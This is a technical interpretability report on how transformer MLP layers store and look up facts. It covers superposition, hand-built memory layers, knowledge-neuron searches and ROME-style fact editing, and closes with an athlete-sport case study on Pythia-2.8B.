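Suppose a layer has to store $F$ facts, each pairing an input with one of $V$ possible answers. There are $V^F$ ways to assign the answers, so specifying one takes at least $F \log_2 V$ bits. For a million facts with a thousand possible answers, that is about 10 million bits. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, use this count as the standard for layers they construct without training.

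Using one neuron per fact would take far more weights than spreading the facts over many neurons. If the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, a plain neuron has 2,000 input and output weights, so each 10-bit fact would take 2,000 weights. Storing a million facts this way would also take a million neurons, while all the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B together have about 459,000.

Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons or dimensions, lets a layer do lookups with less than one neuron each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes storing features from computing new ones. If only a few features are present at a time, the number of dimensions a layer needs to record them grows only as the logarithm of the number of possible features. But a lookup computes a new feature, such as whether two names occur together,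 and this takes more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a ReLU network of fixed depth needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ neurons if its weights can be set to compute any list of $n$ ANDs. They also constructed one with about $\sqrt{n}\,\log n$. Leaving constants aside, a million ANDs would then take thousands of neurons instead of a million. The lower bound applies to networks that can be set to compute any such list, so a particular list may need fewer.

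### Six pairs on four neurons

Suppose James, Jordan, Scott and Thomas can each be a first name or a surname, and a layer has to recognise which two of them occur together, in either order. Each of the six pairs has its own answer. The layer has four neurons, each of which reads three of the names with a bias of −1. Neuron 1, for example, computes ReLU(James + Jordan + Scott − 1), where each name is 1 if present and 0 if absent, as before.

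| Names present | Neuron 1 (ignores Thomas) | Neuron 2 (ignores Scott) | Neuron 3 (ignores Jordan) | Neuron 4 (ignores James) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James, Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| James, Scott | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| James, Thomas | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jordan, Scott | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Jordan, Thomas | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scott, Thomas | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each pair activates a different combination of two neurons, and each neuron's value adds 0.5 to the answers of the three pairs that activate it. After "James Jordan", the right answer gets 1, the answers for the four pairs that share one of its two neurons get 0.5, and the answer for "Scott Thomas", which shares neither, gets 0. The right answer also scores highest for each of the other five pairs.

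None of the four neurons performs the lookup alone. Neuron 1 activates for three names and raises all three answers equally, so it cannot distinguish between them. It identifies "James Jordan" only in combination with neuron 2.

The scores of 0.5 are interference, and they become a problem when more names are present. Suppose attention also brings over "Scott" from elsewhere in the sentence. Neuron 1 then has an activation of 2 and the others have 1, so the answer for "James Thomas" gets a score of 1, the same as a true match, although "Thomas" does not occur in the text. The layer therefore works only if few of its inputs are present at once.

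The saving grows with the number of names. With seven names, seven neurons that read four names each can tell apart all 21 pairs, if any two neurons share exactly two names. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes the general version, in which each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and activates when at least two of them are present. A pair's score is the average activation of all neurons that read both members, which keeps interference small as long as few inputs are active.

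We can't tell from the proof how much a layer of ordinary size can save. Shi and colleagues work out one factor in the bound, $\log_2^8$ of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, this factor is about 25 billion, and there are only about 500 billion pairs of inputs.

### Shared circuits that training finds

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a one-layer ReLU network to compute every pairwise AND of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each neuron in the trained network gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in a pattern that looks random.

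The neurons therefore fall into four classes for any two inputs, such as "Michael" and "Jordan". These are their activations with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs.

| Names present | Positive weight on both | Positive on "Michael" only | Positive on "Jordan" only | Negative weight on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Michael" only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
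| "Jordan" only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. The sign test would misjudge every one of these neurons. Those with positive weights on both names are on in all four cases, so they look like part of a linear route. The other three classes are off for the full name, so they look like correcting neurons, but all of the non-linear excess comes from them.

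In the trained network, the other active inputs add noise to every activation, and the output weights reduce this noise by averaging over the many neurons in each class. Newgas estimates that with few active inputs, the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, whereas in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues it is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. The network learned the shared circuit even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own neuron. Newgas suggests that this is partly due to the penalty on large weights, which has also been proposed as an explanation for duplicate neurons.

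Training doesn't always produce this kind of sharing. When ten or more inputs were active at once, the network sometimes learned a linear route that gave each member of a pair a score of about 0.4. Shi and colleagues describe another task, in which 50 neurons had to apply ReLU to 100 features. When trained on squared error, the network handled only half the features. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, it used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. These results show that gradient descent can find shared circuits, but both networks are tiny, so they don't show how often it does so in language models.

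One can't detect a spread-out lookup by training a classifier on the layer's activations, because a classifier that finds "Michael Jordan" there may have found a combination that the model never uses. According to Shi and colleagues, suitable random one-layer networks already let a classifier read every pairwise AND. Newgas got similar output weights after freezing the first layer at random values.

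### Memories built without training

Dugan and colleagues at Stanford took the opposite approach and constructed MLP layers that store a given list of facts. In their simplest case, the input is an ordered pair of tokens $(i, j)$, written as a vector with 1 in position $i$ and −1 in position $j$, and the layer has to return an arbitrary number $h(i,j)$. The layer has one gated neuron per token. Neuron $i$ has a ReLU gate that reads position $i$, so it is open only if $i$ is the first token. Its input weight for every other token $j$ is $-h(i,j)$, which the −1 in the input turns into $h(i,j)$.

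With 1,000 tokens, 1,000 neurons store 999,000 numbers this way, one in each weight. Each neuron holds 999 facts, and its gate indicates only the first token.

For more realistic inputs, they choose the gate weights at random and find the input weights by solving a system of linear equations, one per fact. To return a token instead of a number, the layer produces a short code and expands it with a fixed matrix. A code of about $\log V$ numbers is enough if the answers' vectors are well separated, because the right answer only has to score higher than the others. The total number of weights is then proportional to $F \log V$, which matches the counting argument. The hash-and-lookup hypothesis, which the Google DeepMind team tested on athletes, also has separate steps for making a code and reading the answer from it.

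In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a simpler recipe based on Hebbian memory, an old model of association that stores each pair of vectors by adding their product to a matrix. The paper calls the two vectors the key and the value. This report calls them the stored input $x_i$ and the stored answer $y_i$, because they belong to a fact and not to a neuron.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of the layer's activations on input $x$. Each neuron has two random weight vectors, and its activation is the product of their readings of $x$. The output weights are

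$$B = \sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top$$

The value of neuron $n$ is therefore $\sum_i \phi_n(x_i)\,y_i$, a mixture of all the stored answers, weighted by how active the neuron is on each stored input. For a new input $q$, the layer returns

$$\mathrm{MLP}(q) = B\,\phi(q) = \sum_i y_i\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(q)\big)$$

The output for a query $q$ is a sum of the stored answers, each weighted by how similar the activations on its stored input $x_i$ are to those on $q$. If the neurons have random weights, this similarity is roughly proportional to $(x_i \cdot q)^2$. Suppose the vectors for "France" and "Germany" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. After suitable scaling, a query with "France" returns "Paris" with weight 1 and "Berlin" with weight 0.36.

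Every further fact adds a little interference of this kind. When the vectors point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues show that the right answer beats every other by a margin of at least about

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ the length of the input vector and $C$ a constant. To keep the margin positive, the number of weights, which is proportional to $md$, has to grow as $F \log F$. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 facts takes about 2.2 times as many. Vectors in language models are more clustered, and the paper proves that this increases the number of weights by a factor that depends on how crowded the inputs and answers are.

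The best of the group's Hebbian constructions still needs 6–10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent to store the same number of facts. An earlier construction by other researchers needs 10–104 times as many as the group's best. The constructions' storage grows at the same rate as that of trained layers, but gradient descent finds a more efficient arrangement that nobody has yet written down.

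The paper also proves that any MLP layer can be written as a Hebbian memory with an adjusted measure of similarity, given a varied enough set of example inputs. This proof has the same weakness as the original key-value formula when used as evidence for a lookup. The "stored answers" in the proof are whatever the layer returns for the examples, so the result also holds for a layer with random weights.

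Inside a transformer, attention gives the MLP layer only an approximate version of the stored input. According to Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, the layer still returns the right answer if the error stays below roughly $\sqrt{d/(F \log F)}$, so it tolerates less error as it stores more facts. In the group's earlier experiments, reported in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and freeze some of the attention weights so that attention could not store the facts instead. These experiments used single-layer transformers, and they show what an MLP layer can store under those conditions.

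The goal of an open challenge from 2026 is to write weights, without using gradient descent, that store random facts in a small network. Each fact assigns a random label to a pair of tokens, so there is no rule to learn. At 90% accuracy, the organisers' weights store about 9.7 times fewer facts than a trained network of the same size. Training only the output weights reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5.

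One hand-written network gives each label a set of neurons, which overlaps with other labels' sets, and keeps the whole set off whenever that label is correct. The output weights are negative, so active neurons lower the scores of the wrong labels whose sets contain them and leave the correct label's score unchanged. A search for active neurons that promote the answer would therefore find none. Trained networks seem to do the reverse and mark a label with active neurons.

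### Neurons or learned features

If no neuron corresponds to a single fact, researchers may need to study a unit other than the neuron. They can train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers hope that each learned direction, or feature, stands for one thing.

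Learned features are only slightly easier to interpret than neurons. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the annotator who found a clear pattern in 14 of 50 Gemma-2-2B neurons also rated features from other sources without knowing which was which. The annotator found a clear pattern in 15 of 50 features from the sparse autoencoder and 27 of 50 from the transcoder, but 16 of those 27 responded only to surface properties such as a particular word.

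The study also ran SAEBench, a set of automatic tests, on five models. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a classifier limited to a few features scored 0.846 at recognising properties such as sentiment when it used autoencoder features and 0.827 when it used neurons. Autoencoder features were better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession (0.170 against 0.041), although the paper calls this score unstable. Neurons were less likely to split one simple concept into several features.

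Neurons from a randomly initialised model scored 0.798 on the classifier test, so the near tie partly reflects how easy the test is for both units.

The transcoder's features mostly differ from the layer's neurons. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a value that closely matched the output direction of a transcoder feature (a cosine above 0.9), and 41% had no match above 0.3. We would expect this if the transcoder had separated features that the neurons store jointly. But Ye and colleagues point out that the transcoder may also have learned features that aren't in the layer, and their analysis can't distinguish the two explanations.

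In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the units by how many of them a model needs for a task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not "managers", and measured the difference in score between the correct verb form and the wrong one. They ranked the units by estimated effect and tested the top ones as a circuit. *Faithfulness* is the share of the score difference that survives when everything outside the circuit is held at its average. *Completeness* is the share that survives when the circuit itself is held at its average. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

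About 200 neurons came close to both, about as many units as the autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the layer's output, where circuits are about 100 times larger, and partly because the usual ranking method is noisy in deep networks.

The neurons in a small circuit for one task may also be used for many other tasks. In the layer with four neurons, each fact uses only two neurons, but each neuron is used for three facts. Subject-verb agreement is also just a choice between two verb forms, which probably takes less storage than thousands of separate facts.

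A second experiment comes closer to a lookup. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers traced 257 neurons with a large estimated effect, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by factors between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, at least one factor changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

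The "say Austin" group has three neurons, and the automatic description of one of them is "words ending in 'un'". On its own, this neuron would look unlikely to hold a fact about Texas. A single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch most answers in a set of 50 questions from the capital to the state, but it supplies the kind of answer, not the fact. The 23 neurons fall into tidy groups partly because the researchers picked them by hand for their descriptions.

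### Restating the tests for groups

For a group of neurons, the quantity to record is the group's total contribution to the answer, relative to a rival answer:

$$C = \sum_{n} a_n\; v_n \cdot (u_{\text{answer}} - u_{\text{rival}})$$

$a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, $v_n$ is its value, and $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding matrix. The comparison with a rival is necessary because raising one answer's score has the same effect on the choice as lowering all the others by the same amount. In the layer with four neurons, instead of adding 0.5 to the answers of the three pairs that activate it, each neuron could subtract 0.5 from the answers of the other three. All six scores would fall by the same amount, so the choice among them would not change.

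The sign argument also applies to groups of neurons, but in a weaker form. If the same ReLU neurons in the group are on for every input tested, the group is linear on those inputs and cannot do anything there that a linear route could not. For a spread-out lookup, $C$ should also be large on trigger inputs and close to zero on near misses, with a clear non-linear excess.

Choosing the group is the hard part. It has to include neurons that are active on near misses and on inputs with neither name, as well as those active on the trigger. In Newgas's circuit, only one of the four classes of neurons is active on the trigger, and its contributions are 1 for the full name, 0.6 for either name alone and 0.2 for neither, which is exactly linear in the number of matching names. Because there are so many possible groups, some group will fit any small set of prompts by chance, so one should choose the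 group on some prompts and test it on others, using the model's own output weights instead of newly trained ones.

Redundancy is also harder to test when many neurons share a lookup. Ablating neuron 1 in the small layer leaves a three-way tie after "James Jordan". If 50 neurons shared the fact equally, ablating one would remove 2% of the score, and the answer would almost certainly survive. With a single lookup neuron, this would suggest that another route supplies the answer, but here it isn't evidence of one. A better test is to ablate larger and larger parts of the group and compare the damage with that from random sets of equally active neurons. Faithfulness and completeness then help to find other routes. If the group is enough on its own, but the answer also survives without it, another route can supply the answer too.

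When a lookup is spread over many neurons, damage to other facts no longer counts against it. Ablating neurons 1 and 2 together removes the answer for "James Jordan", but it also leaves four of the other five pairs tied, with only "Scott Thomas" unaffected. Comparing the facts each neuron affects helps to tell a shared code from duplicate neurons. Duplicates are on for the same inputs, so ablating any of them affects the same facts, while neurons in a shared code have one fact in common and differ on others.

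The most direct test is to copy a whole activation pattern. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 features, researchers moved the activations that one feature produced to the neurons belonging to another feature. The network's top output changed to the second feature in every pair they tested, which is good evidence that the pattern carries the information. Doing the same with two facts in a language model would require knowing which neurons make up each pattern.

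## What editing a stored fact shows

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution, while an edit replaces it. For example, an edit can make a model answer "golf" instead of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan". A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited place stored the fact, because an edit can also work in a place that added nothing to the original answer. Many papers still treat it as proof of storage.

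### Finding and altering knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong et al., 2021) introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for neurons that express a particular fact. The paper studied a version of BERT that has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons and predicts a masked word from the text around it. A prompt for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland might be "The capital of Ireland is ____". The data covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with almost nine phrasings per relation on average.

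The search for a fact's neurons has three steps.

1. For each phrasing, score every neuron at the masked position by how much it affects the probability of the correct answer.
2. Keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only those that pass for at least 70% of the phrasings, and adjust this percentage until facts have between two and five neurons on average. This step should discard neurons that respond to the wording.

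Let $a$ be the neuron's ordinary activation and $P(z)$ the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets the activation to $z$. The score is

$$a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha = P(a)-P(0)$$

The score on the left side equals the drop in probability from zero ablation of that one neuron, shown on the right. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. Like ablation, the score would therefore also be high for a neuron that amplifies a signal instead of storing the fact. Most of the neurons they found are in the top layers, at the position where the model predicts the answer, and one would expect to find amplifiers there too.

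The search found about four neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. This difference is partly expected, because the search had already selected neurons for their effect on the answer.

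Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. Average activation was 0.485 when the text mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and the object was masked. It was 0.019 when the text mentioned only the subject and a random word was masked. The two conditions differ in the kind of word that was masked as well as in whether the text states the fact. "The capital of France is" would be a better near-miss input, because it would also activate a neuron that promotes capitals in general.

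To change a fact, the researchers dropped neurons shared by many facts with the same relation, then subtracted the old answer's embedding from each remaining neuron's value and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer ranked first in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons gave 4.7% and 0%, so the choice of neurons matters. But a random neuron is probably almost inactive on any given prompt, in which case changing its value does very little. A stricter control would use neurons that are just as active on the prompt but have no effect on the answer.

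### Writing a new pair into a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, edited a whole MLP layer. They chose where to edit by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model usually no longer gives the right answer, and then restores one internal state at a time. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the answer's probability, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at that token. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject at this token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

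Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's output weights as a matrix $W$ that turns a list of activations into the layer's output. Below, $p$ is a pattern of activations (the paper's "key") and $t$ is the target output (the paper's "value"). The edit has three steps.

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and average the layer's activations at the name's last token. This gives $p$.
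2. Search for a vector $t$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a".
3. Replace $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(t-Wp)\,(C^{-1}p)^\top}{p^\top C^{-1}p}$$

The matrix $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by $p$ gives exactly $t$. For another activation pattern $q$, the output changes by the fraction $p^\top C^{-1}q \,/\, p^\top C^{-1}p$ of the full edit, so any text that activates the layer in a similar way also gets part of the edit.

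The edit adds a multiple of the same vector, $t-Wp$, to each neuron's value vector, so it does not single out a lookup neuron. Meng and colleagues say their view of the layer differs from Geva and colleagues' neuron-by-neuron reading.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements built for this purpose. For 7,500 statements in GPT-2 XL, it measures how often an edit made the new answer more probable than the true one, and how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects.

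| Method | New answer ahead on the edited statement | New answer ahead on rephrasings | True answer ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Of the methods compared, only ROME made reliable edits with little damage to facts about similar subjects. The knowledge-neuron method hardly changed anything, though it was developed for BERT.

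However, the scores on rephrasings and similar subjects are weaker evidence about lookups than they seem. The rephrasings keep the exact wording of the subject, and ROME acts at the last token of the subject's name, where the activations are probably much the same whatever question follows. The similar subjects share the true answer with the edited one, as Marseille shares "France" with Paris. Their names usually have no part in common with the edited subject's name, so they are not near misses in the way that Michael Phelps and Barbara Jordan are for Michael Jordan.

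### An edit works on a lookup neuron and on a linear route

Suppose one model has a lookup neuron that adds 2 to the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan". Another model uses the linear route from the redundancy argument, which adds 1 for each name. In both models, the strongest other token always scores 1.5.

The experimenter now changes the answer to "golf". In the first model, the experimenter replaces "basketball" with "golf" in the neuron's value. The second model has no neuron to edit, but the ROME formula works on any matrix, including one that takes the two names as direct input. With $p=(1,1)$ and $C$ equal to the identity matrix, the edit subtracts 1 from each name's weight to "basketball" and adds 1 to each name's weight to "golf".

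| Input | Lookup neuron, before | Lookup neuron, after | Linear route, before | Linear route, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball 2 | golf 2 | basketball 2 | golf 2 |
| Michael Phelps | 0 | 0 | basketball 1 | golf 1 |
| Barbara Jordan | 0 | 0 | basketball 1 | golf 1 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits succeed, and both leave the top answer unchanged for the other three names. The circuits differ only in the score of "golf" after the near misses, so an experimenter who records only the top answer would not see the difference.

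The ROME formula relies on an old observation that any linear map can serve as a memory for pairs of vectors. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses this to apply ROME to several linear maps inside Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The method doesn't require neurons that switch on or off.

Even the scores on near misses can mislead. Suppose the model with the linear route also has a neuron that is on only for Michael Jordan, with an activation of 1, and that promotes "Chicago" but adds nothing to "basketball". If the experimenter adds 3 times the direction for "golf" to the neuron's value, "golf" scores 3 after "Michael Jordan" and beats "basketball", which still scores 2. The scores on near misses don't change, because the neuron is off for them. The edit is reliable and specific, although the neuron never supplied the sport. Its specificity shows that the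 neuron recognises the full name, which is the pattern claim.

An experimenter can detect this by recording how much the neuron contributes to the answer before the edit and replacing only that amount. The lookup neuron contributed 2 to "basketball", so moving 2 from "basketball" to "golf" changes the answer. The "Chicago" neuron contributed nothing, so there is nothing to move. Dai and colleagues did not limit their edit this way. They subtracted and added fixed multiples of the two embeddings, regardless of what the value had contained. ROME has no such limit either, since it searches for any output that produces the new answer.

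### Does finding a fact predict where to edit it?

If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this separately for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible.

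Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and its successor usually edit. Yet ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

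Since ROME works almost perfectly at nearly every layer, it leaves little variance for tracing to explain. Most of the variance due to the choice of layer probably comes from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, as well as erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Across these variants, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The gain was no larger even on a task they designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer from a noisy version of the subject's name.

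Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that other layers have accumulated: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows which internal states carry a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. They still see value in tracing, which drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues also found that edits carry over best to rephrasings when made in the middle layers that tracing picks out, but they compared averages, and Hase and colleagues found that the pattern does not hold for individual facts. Hase and colleagues' evidence comes from short factual prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

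Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that even a comparison with random places can mislead. They studied truthfulness rather than facts, and attention heads rather than neurons, in a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier study had chosen 16 of the model's 1,024 heads because simple classifiers could best tell true from false answers there, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. Wang and Veitch made the same edit to 16 random heads, in 16 separate trials, and it was much less effective. Taken alone, this result would be strong evidence for the chosen heads.

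The researchers then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as tuning the output weights of every head. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched that performance, and none of the five had been good at telling true from false answers. The fixed vectors had come from the same activations they used to choose the heads, which probably favoured the chosen ones.

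As Wang and Veitch describe the method, each edit could write only through its own heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what a single head can do alone. It does show that a weak edit's failure at random places is poor evidence that those places could not have controlled the output.

### Grammar, reversals and synonyms

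Niu and colleagues applied the knowledge-neuron search to grammar, using BERT's predictions of "this", "that", "these" or "those" before a noun. The search found two neurons. It identified one for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% of pairings with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that were not used in the search, such as "two" and "several".

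It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. Altering the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form. Editing facts may not work much better. In other researchers' tests, which Niu and colleagues cite, knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

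Niu and colleagues then gave ROME two harder tests. If an edit makes a model say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also say so when the prompt begins with "Rome". If an edit makes it say that a lawyer treats toothache, it should also say that a lawyer treats "tooth pain". In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the edits succeeded on 96–100% of the original statements, but on only 24–34% of the reversed ones and 52–58% of those with synonyms. Niu and colleagues call the knowledge-neuron thesis an oversimplification at best, and say that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

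Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction, and that changing both directions takes two edits. A lookup table would also behave this way, since an entry that returns "Ottawa" for "capital of Canada" does not return "Canada" for "Ottawa", and an entry for "toothache" need not respond to "tooth pain". These failures count against the claim that the layer stores knowledge, if knowledge includes what follows from a fact, but not against a lookup, which needs only a pattern and an output. The low success rates are a more serious problem for the lookup account, because a lookup neuron should control the answer on the inputs that trigger it.

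### Neurons that change with the question

If a fact has its own neurons, the search should find the same ones however the question is phrased. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the search separately for each phrasing. For each fact, they calculated what share of all the neurons found came up for more than one phrasing, and called the fact inconsistent if this share fell below a threshold. Under all three search methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. Even the consistent facts in Llama 3 had an average share below 0.2, compared with 0.03 for the inconsistent ones.

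Edits to Llama 3 confirmed the difference between consistent and inconsistent facts. Each edit erased the values of the neurons found for one phrasing and was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete success. For inconsistent facts, the score was 0.34 on that phrasing and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, it was 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other phrasings to 0.40, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 105% and damaged many unrelated facts.

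Chen and colleagues keep the idea of knowledge neurons but propose that the neurons belong to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects which of them respond. When they reduced the strongest attention scores, the neurons found for the question became much less active, while other neurons hardly changed. But attention supplies much of any neuron's input, so weakening it would also make an ordinary lookup neuron less active. The result can therefore be explained without a separate selection mechanism.

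Their proposal also led to a better editing method, which chose neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little across phrasings. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing these neurons scored 0.30 on other phrasings and raised perplexity by only 9%.

A lookup spread over many neurons could also explain the inconsistency. If a hundred neurons each supply a little of the answer, small differences between two phrasings determine which four or five pass the threshold. The search would then return different neurons for each phrasing, even though the model used the same group both times.

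Several of the same researchers later ablated sparse-autoencoder features and knowledge neurons in Gemma-2-2B (*The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Removing features from the residual stream after the MLP layers lowered the answer's probability by about 85%, against 45% for the neurons. But this can also remove an answer that no MLP neuron supplied. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison, and removing them lowered the probability by 73%. That is still a larger drop than for the neurons, which fits the idea that single neurons hold only fragments of a fact, though some of the features may only amplify the answer.

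### What an edit would have to show

An edit can support the claim that a neuron looks up an answer if the edit replaces only the neuron's contribution and the effects match those of a lookup. If the Michael Jordan neuron looks up the answer, replacing its "basketball" with "golf" would have the following effects.

| Test | Result expected from a lookup neuron | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
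| Other phrasings, such as "The sport Michael Jordan played was" | The answer changes to "golf" | The neuron responds to the wording of one question |
| Near misses, such as Michael Phelps | The score of "golf" does not change | The neuron responds to one name, or the edit changed a linear route |
| Facts that depend on the sport, such as the equipment he used | They change if later layers use the neuron's output | The neuron promotes the answer's token, or the model stores those facts separately |
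| Unrelated facts, such as his birthplace | They do not change | The neuron serves several facts |
| The same edit on other neurons that are equally active for Michael Jordan | The answer does not change | The edit overrides the answer wherever one makes it |

Tests on related facts are the hardest to interpret. Niu and colleagues describe an evaluation by other researchers that changed Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard and then asked in which city he had studied. Edits carried over to such questions about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rephrasings. Editing a real lookup neuron could leave the city unchanged if the neuron raises only the score of "Harvard" at the end of the prompt. If the city changes, the edit has altered something that later layers use as the fact, but that could be an earlier layer's answer that the neuron passes on.

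The near-miss test needs the scores of all candidate answers, because a linear route can spread part of an edit to "Michael" and "Jordan" without changing the top answer for either. The experimenter also needs to ablate the edited neuron. If the old answer, "basketball", returns, another route was already supplying it, and the edit had only outweighed that route.

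## A full test on athletes and their sports

Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied most of these tests in *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), an attempt to reverse-engineer how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team chose athletes because one part of a name seldom identifies the sport. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model has to combine the two names.

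### Cutting the model down to five layers

The Google DeepMind team started with a larger list of athletes from Wikidata and kept about 1,500 for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right sport, which was always baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt first gave the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, then asked for the athlete's sport. This selection can include lucky guesses. The team points out that if the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it did not know, about 333 of them would look like recalled facts. The 50% threshold reduces this problem.

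They then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and measured how often the result still gave the right sport.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, because of how the team selected athletes |
| Layers 0–15, then a linear readout of the sport | 98% |
| The same, given only the name and without attention from layer 2 on | 94% |
| The same, but stopping after layer 6 | 85% |
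| The same, also without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |
| The same, with fixed attention patterns, on two-token names only | 86% |

The linear readout comes from the model's own weights. At the end of the prompt, several attention heads attend to the last token of the athlete's name and add the sport to the output. The most important is head 20 in layer 16, partly because the others use its output. A head with a fixed attention pattern is a linear map, so the team multiplied this head's matrices by the unembedding rows for the three sports. The resulting classifier needed no training and is harder to overfit than a trained one.

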